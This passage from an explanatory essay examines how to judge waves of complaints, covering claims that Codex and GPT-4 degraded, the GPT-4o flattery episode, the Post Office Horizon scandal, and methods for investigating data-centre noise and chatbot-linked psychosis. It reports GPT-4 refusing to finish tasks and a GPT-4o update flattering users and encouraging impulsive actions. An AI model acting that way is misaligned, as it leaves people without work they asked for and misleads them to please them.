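OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to save space. Another fault made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

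They also ruled out some suspected causes, finding that neither recent changes to the instructions nor two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model had done any harm. Publishing these negative results makes the company's positive ones more believable.

But the investigation missed a fault that was serious for a minority of users. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes how Codex was removing settings that other programs need to find fast mathematical software. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. johnzfitch sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce the problem on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The fault had been in the public version for 100 days, including all of OpenAI's investigation.

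It affected only people with certain set-ups, so it can't explain most of the complaints about Codex. But it shows that a company can investigate in good faith, find no large problem, and still be wrong about some of its users.

### Did GPT-4 get lazy in winter?

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 was refusing to finish tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* describes a popular theory that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional.

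Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the theory by asking GPT-4 Turbo for the same piece of code 477 times with instructions giving the date as May, and 477 times with the date as December. The December answers were about 5 per cent shorter, averaging 4,086 in length against 4,298 for May, according to figures Willison reproduced. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

The test still gives little support for a winter slump, because it compared only two dates on one task. May and June might have differed just as much. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the date given to six other models and found that swapping one ordinary date for another typically switched 6.6 per cent of test answers between right and wrong. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so average scores moved by only about two points. To show a winter slump, Lynch would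 have needed to test every month on several tasks and find consistently shorter answers in winter. Code that is 5 per cent shorter is also a much milder problem than an unfinished task.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo in November, shortly before the complaints. OpenAI announced a new version in *New embedding models and API updates* (January 2024), and CIO Dive quotes the company as saying that the new version was meant to reduce "laziness". So the complaint about unfinished work was probably right, though the seasonal explanation remains unproven.

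### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had declined centred on *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of the model on several tasks. The table includes a result from the first version of the paper, which Futurism treated as confirmation of users' complaints.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
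|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes, first version of the paper | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from other numbers, revised version | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that ran after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

The figures in the first row are misleading because every number in that test was prime. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) describes how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discovered this. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. When they used 500 numbers that were not prime, the decline disappeared. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they call the two versions "equally awful" at the task and argue that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper didn't show a loss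 of ability.

They were right about the flaw in the test, but "equally awful" goes too far. Chen and colleagues' revised test used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The March version scored 84 per cent, so it was doing more than guessing. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about four. The June version had stopped working through the problem, but it may still have been able to.

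The results for code are clearer. The June version wrote better programs but put formatting marks around them, so most no longer ran as delivered. A business that fed GPT-4's answers straight into other software would have been right to complain that its system had stopped working, but wrong to conclude that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

### When users liked the fault

OpenAI confirmed the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update.

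Some expert testers warned before the release that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The favourable ratings should have carried little weight as evidence that the model was not too flattering. People often enjoy agreement, and OpenAI thinks that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped cause the problem. An overly flattering model was therefore at least as likely to get good ratings as one that was not.

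The testers' unease was not proof either. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If such doubts were common, the warning would have been weak evidence.

OpenAI confirmed that the update flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, but not that it had made anyone ill.

### The Post Office operators

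The Horizon scandal in the UK involved ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it shows how much harm an organisation can do by trusting its system over the people who use it. The Post Office began using Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The software sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office made branch operators repay the supposed losses and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

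Many Post Office branch operators said that when they rang the helpline about shortfalls in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, staff told them nobody else was having this problem. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. New laws quashed hundreds of operators' convictions in 2024.

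Each operator looked like an isolated case because only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many others had reported the same thing. "Nobody else has complained" is evidence only if the person saying it has checked. Even then, it is weaker evidence if others with the same problem blame themselves or are afraid to report it.

### What the confirmed complaints had in common

The most useful complaints contained something that another person could check. A user is unlikely to have imagined Thai characters in an English sentence, and they point towards a particular kind of fault. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a user found Codex "progressively awful" and wondered, "Maybe it's me", but also said that other tools answered the "same question" much faster. That comparison could be valuable, but an engineer would need to know the question to repeat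 it.

A sudden change on a known date also helps, because engineers can compare it with what they altered that day. Researchers outside the company can find such dates by asking a model the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes six days in September 2026 when Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cut-off than usual. On the same days, its comments were about 16 per cent longer and it gave proposed political reforms lower scores. A user who noticed a difference that week would have had good evidence that it was real, even without knowing the cause.

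Agreement between users is stronger evidence if they have not read each other's complaints. If a thousand people say online that Claude has become stupid, they may all have got the idea from one popular post. If ten people separately report that it becomes forgetful after they take a long break, publicity is a much less likely explanation.

A reproducible example is the strongest evidence, since an engineer can run it on the old and new versions and have someone judge the answers without knowing which version produced which. Complaints about illness rarely allow this kind of test, because a person can't live through the same month again under different conditions.

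A complaint that lacks these features may still be right. The Claude Code problems of 2026 looked vague and inconsistent until Anthropic separated them, and its 2025 routing error at first affected fewer than 1% of requests.

We also can't estimate from these cases how often such complaints are right. The cases are well known because someone found an answer, and companies seldom publish anything about complaints that lead nowhere. For the same reason, nobody knows how many mistaken complaints were also specific, sudden and widely shared. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to collect every complaint about a product over some period, before anyone knew which were justified, and then follow up on each one.

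## How should a wave of complaints be investigated, and what should people be told?

People investigating illness can seldom repeat the original conditions as software engineers can, so they have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

When residents suspect that something local is causing cancer, US health departments already investigate and report back to them. *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022) sets out the advice of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Its methods need some adapting for complaints about AI systems. Nobody keeps a register of headaches or chatbot delusions, as states do for cancer, so investigators have to find the cases themselves. Expectation can cause headaches but not tumours, and the guidelines pay little attention to the publicity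 that can create it. Tumours usually take years to develop, but a hum that wakes people should stop waking them on the first quiet night, so investigators can run some quick tests.

The table adapts the guidelines to complaints about AI and adds steps for expectation and publicity.

| Step | For a data centre | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the complaint before suggesting a cause | Ask about health, sleep and dates before mentioning the data centre | Ask about sleep, drugs and earlier illness before mentioning the chatbot |
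| 2. Define a case | For example, an adult living within a kilometre who wakes on at least three nights a week | For example, a first psychotic episode, diagnosed by a doctor who doesn't know how much the patient used a chatbot |
| 3. Check that the instrument could detect the exposure | Put a calibrated recorder in the bedroom | Run the company's detector on conversations that clinicians have already judged |
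| 4. Estimate the expected number of cases | Do the same survey in a similar town with no data centre | Find the rate among similar people who use chatbots little |
| 5. Compare the timing with the exposure and the publicity | Use symptom diaries, the operator's machine log and the date each resident first heard the claim | Use chat logs, medical notes and the date each family first heard of "AI psychosis" |
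| 6. Look for a dose-response relationship (more harm with more exposure) | Compare sleep with the noise in each bedroom | Compare symptoms with earlier hours of use and with how often the chatbot endorsed delusions |
| 7. Run a blinded or randomised test where ethical | Slow the fans on randomly chosen nights | Send late-night reminders to take a break to randomly chosen volunteers |
| 8. Test rival explanations | Check for fumes, expectation and ordinary illness | Check for lost sleep, drugs and an illness already under way |
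| 9. Publish what would change the verdict | State how much better residents must sleep on quiet nights for the hum to be the likely cause | State what difference between heavy and light users would count as harm |

### Recording complaints and counting cases

US health departments hear of more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters a year, according to an American Cancer Society figure that Foster and colleagues cite. The departments can't study every cluster in depth, so the guidelines have three phases. Staff first record the concern on a standard form, then assess it against ten criteria, and only then consider a full study. The form includes a question about how the caller learned of the problem, which would be just as useful for complaints about AI.

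*Procedure for the assessment of low frequency noise complaints* (Moorhouse, Waddington and Adams, 2005), written for British councils, recommends interviewing the complainant before taking any measurements. The interviewer asks when and where the person hears the noise, whether anyone else hears it, and whether it is also present elsewhere. Complainants often describe something like a diesel engine idling in the distance. Moorhouse and colleagues warn that they may have picked up such phrases from something they read, so the interviewer should try to find out. That question is better left until the end, because asking about articles on infrasound could suggest the idea to the complainant.

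Investigators should then write down what counts as a case before counting any. For cancer, Foster and colleagues specify the type of cancer, the population, the area and the period. They note that changing the area can create or hide a cluster by accident. If someone draws a boundary around the homes of people who are already ill, the rate inside it will look alarming. Researchers create the same problem if they try cutoffs of two, four and six hours a day for a "heavy user" of chatbots and publish whichever gives the most striking result.

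The definition should also keep unrelated illnesses apart. A combined count of headaches, seizures and blood clots means little unless there is some reason to think one exposure causes all of them. The definition should also cover everyone who has the illness, including people who don't blame the data centre or chatbot.

The next calculation compares the number of cases observed, *O*, with the number expected, *E*. The ratio is *O*/*E*, and Foster and colleagues give a formula for its margin of error:

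(√*O* ± 0.98)² / *E*

Suppose records from similar towns predict two new cases of epilepsy among the neighbours of a bitcoin mine, and investigators find five. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 2.5, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 5.2, so the extra cases could be due to chance, or the mine could have multiplied the risk by five. Investigations of a single neighbourhood will often produce results this imprecise. If investigators pooled ten similar sites and found 50 cases where they expected 20, the ratio would still be 2.5, but the margin of error would narrow to between 1.9 and 3.2.

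The comparison towns should resemble the neighbourhood in age and income but not in the suspected exposure. A town beside another noisy data centre could have the same excess of illness, which would hide the effect.

The second phase uses CDC's *Decision Making Form for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*. Six of its ten questions concern the number and pattern of cases, and four concern the environment. One of these four is whether anyone has raised an environmental concern. The answer is always yes when residents complain about a data centre, so it is not evidence that the data centre made them ill. But a yes to any of the four is a reason to consider environmental data or bring in another agency, even if the number of cases is normal. This is sensible because noise that keeps people awake needs attention even without a cluster of disease.

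### The shelter beside a landfill

The investigation Masley describes at the Maryland charity for homeless people illustrates several of these steps, including some that went wrong. The charity's administrative building and men's shelter were next to a closed landfill, where flares burned off methane. On 4 February 2019 staff in the administrative building reported very loud noise and strong vibration, and some felt dizzy or had pressure in their ears. Heavy rain had probably changed the flow of gas faster than the flare's controls could adjust. The staff moved out within a week. After a second loud episode on 17 May, the shelter moved too.

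In June, investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) took measurements and interviewed 46 staff. Of these, 24 reported symptoms, most commonly headache, that they thought were, or might be, related to the noise or vibration (Chiu, Brueck and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of Low Frequency Noise, Infrasound, and Health Symptoms*).

While a flare was running, the strongest sound in the administrative building was at 20 hertz and reached 71 decibels. This is about 7 decibels below the average hearing threshold, so a few people with sensitive hearing might have heard it. When the operators shut the flares down, the typical level at that frequency fell by 17 decibels, which leaves little doubt that the flares were the source. The levels were well below any that the investigators considered likely to damage health.

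Most of the measurements, however, lasted only 30 to 45 seconds, and the flares were running normally at the time. Moorhouse and colleagues recommend recording for at least three days in most cases. Nobody had measured the noise during the two loud episodes, and Chiu and colleagues accept that it was probably louder then. Their readings are useful for assessing an ordinary day in June, but they are very weak evidence about what happened on 4 February.

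The investigators also compared dBC with dBA to see whether low frequencies dominated the sound. The typical gap was 29 decibels in the administrative building and 16 in the shelter, so they thought the noise was more likely to annoy people in the administrative building. But the two buildings had almost the same C-weighted level, with medians of 60 and 61 dBC. The gap was larger in the administrative building because it was much quieter at higher frequencies, at 31 dBA compared with 45. The rumble was no stronger there, but other sounds did less to mask it. (Both buildings were empty at the time, and conversation would have narrowed the gap.)

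Staff in rooms facing the flares were about as likely to have symptoms as everyone else, but the noise was also similar in rooms that faced the flares and rooms that did not. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether there was a dose-response relationship, with more noise causing more illness. Nor does it show that the flares were harmless.

Symptoms affected 19 of the 29 administrative staff (66 per cent) and five of the 17 shelter staff (29 per cent), who worked in a separate building. Chiu and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.13), because they compared the administrative staff's share of the 24 people with symptoms to their share of everyone interviewed. Comparing the two rates directly, using a test from elsewhere in their report, gives p = 0.03, so the administrative staff were probably worse affected. It is hard to say why, because there are several possible reasons.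 The rumble was more noticeable in their building, their loud episode may have been worse, and they had spent longer worrying about the noise.

Another weakness was that the investigators asked only about symptoms that staff linked to the noise or vibration. A headache that someone blamed on tiredness didn't count, so the results can't show whether these staff had more headaches than people in other offices.

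From interviews and medical records, the investigators found another plausible cause for three of the nine people with vertigo or balance problems, and for two of the 14 with ear symptoms. The administrative building also had a persistent smell, which a consultant had earlier traced to a sealant in the ventilation ducts. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the symptoms probably had different causes in different people, which fits the evidence better than a single answer for everyone about whether the flares were to blame.

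### Testing on random nights

The Maryland investigators could shut the flares down, but by then nobody was working in the buildings. A data-centre operator could run a better test by slowing the fans on 20 of the next 40 nights, chosen at random, while residents who don't know the schedule wear sleep trackers. If one resident's sleep typically varies by 45 minutes from night to night, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 40 minutes for that person. With 25 residents, it could detect an average difference of about 8 minutes, provided their good and bad nights didn't coincide for other reasons, such as storms.

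Some residents would hear that the fans were slower, so the test wouldn't be fully blinded. It would still show whether quieter fans improved sleep, which is what the residents most need to know. Testing infrasound separately would mean changing it without changing the audible noise, which may be impossible with a real machine. For ethical reasons, the operator should never make the site louder than usual for the test.

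Psychosis is too rare to study in a chatbot trial of practical size, but researchers could test whether a safeguard helps people sleep. California now requires chatbots to remind young users every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist at Stanford, supports fast action by the states, but Mills Rodrigo notes that such disclosures are untested. A company could randomly assign some adult volunteers to receive extra reminders after midnight, then compare how long the two groups slept. It should not withhold crisis help from anyone for the comparison.

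Investigators should publish their plan before they see the results, so that neither the operator nor the residents can change the standard of evidence afterward. Foster and colleagues recommend showing the plan to a committee of local residents before the study begins. For the fan test, the plan might state that an average improvement of 15 minutes would count as evidence that the hum disturbs sleep, and that a margin of error excluding 15 minutes would count against an effect that large.

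### Combining the evidence

Investigators can use likelihood ratios to weigh different results together. They start with the odds that an explanation is right and multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Residents of a street say that a data centre's hum wakes them. From experience with similar complaints, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 per cent) that the hum is the main cause. She then learns three things:

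- The bad nights began in the week that new fans started running, before any local publicity. She thinks this had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the hum is the main cause and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, so the ratio is 3.
- People in the noisiest bedrooms sleep no worse than their neighbours. She puts the chances at 30 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.5.
- Residents slept longer on randomly chosen nights when the fans were slow. She puts the chances at 80 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4. The 20 per cent allows for luck and for residents who noticed the quiet and expected to sleep well.

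The odds become

(1/4) × 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5

or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent. The hum is now more likely than not to be the main cause, but there is still a 40 per cent chance that it isn't.

People who start with different odds will reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The three ratios multiply to 6, so an operator who started at 1 to 20 would end at 6 to 20, or a probability of 23 per cent. A resident who started at even odds would end at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If the investigator publishes the ratios separately from her starting odds, the two of them can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

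This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose ten neighbours all say that their trouble began in the week the fans started. Multiplying by 3 ten times would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to nearly 15,000 to 1. But if they met beforehand and nine of them adopted the first one's date, their reports count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds should rise only to 3 to 4. Likewise, ten flattering replies in one chat log are mostly evidence of a single fact, that this chatbot flattered this user.

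Mistakes of this kind can have terrible consequences. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at one in 73 million. He multiplied the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,543, by itself, as if the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. The Royal Statistical Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor with concerns about how statistics were used in the case. Appeal judges quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because of medical evidence that the defence had never seen.

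The figure was also misleading because it left out the rival explanation. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are double murders of babies, and the jury needed to compare the likelihood of each. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the society on suspicious deaths in hospitals, points out that investigators often don't know whether there has been a killing at all. Similarly, investigators of chatbot psychosis may not know whether there are any extra cases, as well as what caused them if there are.

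### Acting before the cause is known

Investigators can recommend a cheap repair before they have proof. A measure is worth taking if the probability that it will help, multiplied by the benefit, is greater than its cost. Suppose quieter fans cost $50,000 and would prevent $500,000 worth of harm to residents if the hum is waking them. The fans are worth buying if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the hum is responsible. The investigator in the example initially put that chance at 20 per cent, so she could have recommended the fans before collecting any evidence. Closing a $50 million data centre to prevent the same harm would not be worthwhile even if she were certain that the hum was the cause.

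Quieter fans would help under several explanations of the complaints. They would wake fewer people and rattle fewer windows. They might also reduce a nocebo effect, because the sound can remind people of the danger they fear, but they would not cure migraines. The City of Linn Valley also suggests variable-speed cooling equipment and limits on the hours when operators test their generators.

Chiu and colleagues recommended that the landfill's operators reduce turbulence in the flares, even though the noise they measured was not known to harm health. They also suggested asking an engineer about double-glazed windows. The windows are less certain to help, because glass blocks high frequencies better than low ones. They could make a room quieter overall but leave the rumble more noticeable, as it was in the administrative building. Someone should measure the low frequencies again after any repair.

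A repair can also destroy evidence. If an operator replaces the fans, moves the generators and compensates the neighbours in the same week, nobody will learn which helped. Collecting a few nights of recordings and sleep diaries beforehand would take little effort. An operator with several noisy units could also repair them in random order.

For chatbots, the best measures are safeguards that make sense whatever caused the user's distress. A chatbot should direct a suicidal person to help even if the conversation had nothing to do with their despair. But a safeguard that flags too many healthy people will annoy them, and some may stop confiding in anyone.

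Broader restrictions should match the problem more closely. Mills Rodrigo reports that Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental-health treatment, but not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, estimates that only about 5 per cent of the conversations in the project's collection began with someone seeking therapy. The collection is self-selected, but if the true share is close to that, these bans will do little to prevent delusions, though they may still protect people from bad treatment.

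### What to tell people

In an experiment by Crichton and Petrie, volunteers watched an alarming video about turbine noise. Explaining the nocebo effect to some of them afterward relieved their symptoms, while those who instead heard biological theories became even more worried about the noise. The two groups found their explanations about equally convincing, at 82 and 83 out of 100, so residents who hear only one explanation may accept it whether or not it is right.

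An explanation may help much less when someone has been ill for years. Crichton and Petrie cite a study of people who believed that mobile phones made them ill. Telling these people that they had been unable to distinguish a real signal from a sham one did not reduce their symptoms. Crichton and Petrie suggest that this might have worked better if the researchers had explained the psychology first. They also warn that people can feel offended and discredited when someone suggests a psychological cause.

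Investigators should mention the nocebo effect only after a proper search for a physical cause, and they should explain that it happens to healthy people. An official who brings it up before measuring the noise will sound dismissive and may also be wrong.

Keeping quiet to avoid frightening people isn't a good alternative. Residents have a right to know what investigators found in their bedrooms, and they need the information to protect themselves. If they later discover that officials concealed it, they will have good reason to distrust the next reassurance. But a notice can be honest without listing 20 vague symptoms to watch for. It might read:

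"The fans are audible at night in 14 of the 40 homes we measured, and noise at this level can disturb sleep. The operator will slow them from Monday. We found no infrasound strong enough for people to hear. We do not yet know why some residents have headaches. We recommend seeing a doctor about any new or severe symptom, whatever you think is causing it."

Linn Valley's guide similarly tells residents that reports of symptoms deserve attention but don't prove that infrasound caused them, and it explains how investigators could find out. It also repeats the usual list of headaches, nausea and anxiety, which could prompt some readers to notice them. A town unsure about its wording could send each of two versions to randomly chosen streets and later ask everyone about their worries and symptoms.

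Warnings about chatbots and delusions should be more specific, because describing the illness is less likely to cause it and relatives need to know when to act. Someone who has stopped sleeping, has given up prescribed medication, or believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission needs medical help quickly, whether or not the chatbot caused the problem. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that not asking about chatbot use is "flying blind". Doctors should ask about it as well as sleep and drugs.

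A general warning that chatbots dull the mind carries more risk, because lapses of memory and concentration are so common.

### Fair process and independent investigators

At the Maryland charity, 42 of the 46 staff trusted their employer to look after their health and safety at work. Only 15 trusted the county, which owned the buildings, the landfill and the flares. Thirty-five people commented on the county's communication, and 27 of them said there had been none. Over half the staff who answered did not feel comfortable going back.

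The investigators' 2019 report treats distrust mainly as a reason to listen to staff before sending them back, because people made to work somewhere they consider unsafe may lose faith in their employer and leave. Masley says the investigators concluded that distrust was affecting how staff experienced their symptoms, but the report doesn't go that far.

The county would have had a conflict of interest investigating its own flares. Its health officials, the charity and a mobile clinic instead asked NIOSH to do it. Data-centre operators and local governments that depend on their taxes have similar conflicts. An outside investigator should have access to the machine logs and the right to publish without the operator's approval. The main obstacle to investigating complaints about chatbots is that the companies hold most of the conversations. Lin told Mills Rodrigo that he wants the companies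 to be more transparent so that regulators can make better decisions.

Foster and colleagues recommend that the agency and the community each name a contact, and that the agency tell residents when to expect news. Residents can also provide information that officials lack, such as how people once used a site or who has moved away. Chatbot users don't live in one place, so an equivalent committee might include former users, relatives, people with psychosis and people who find chatbots helpful.

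Whether fairness prevents illness is less clear. Crichton, quoted by Joshi, is too confident in saying that fair processes around wind farms "will neutralise community anxiety and alleviate health complaints". Joshi credits community advocates, an independent government commissioner and better behaviour by developers with helping to end Australia's campaigns about wind turbine syndrome. These all came in the same period, so it is hard to know how much each one mattered. He also recalls companies that tried and failed to improve relations after a dispute had started.

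Fewer complaints might not mean less illness either. Neighbours who share in a data centre's profits have a reason to keep quiet about a hum that still wakes them. Researchers who want to know whether a fairer process improves health should measure sleep and symptoms instead of counting complaints. Residents deserve a fair process even if it has no effect on their health. They are also more likely to let an investigator put a recorder in their bedroom if they trust her.

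Some people will still have no answer when the investigation ends. Moorhouse and colleagues say that in 50 to 80 per cent of low-frequency noise cases, investigators find no environmental sound that could explain the person's distress. Some of these people sleep in a car or shed to escape the noise. A hearing test may help if someone suggests it tactfully and not at the first visit, but only a minority turn out to have tinnitus. *UK-wide Support Infrastructure for Low Frequency Noise Sufferers* (Moorhouse, Baguley and Husband, 2011) describes a separate project that the British government later funded to improve the help available when nobody can find a source. An investigator who finds nothing in a bedroom should tell the resident so, and then help them find treatment for whatever is keeping them awake.
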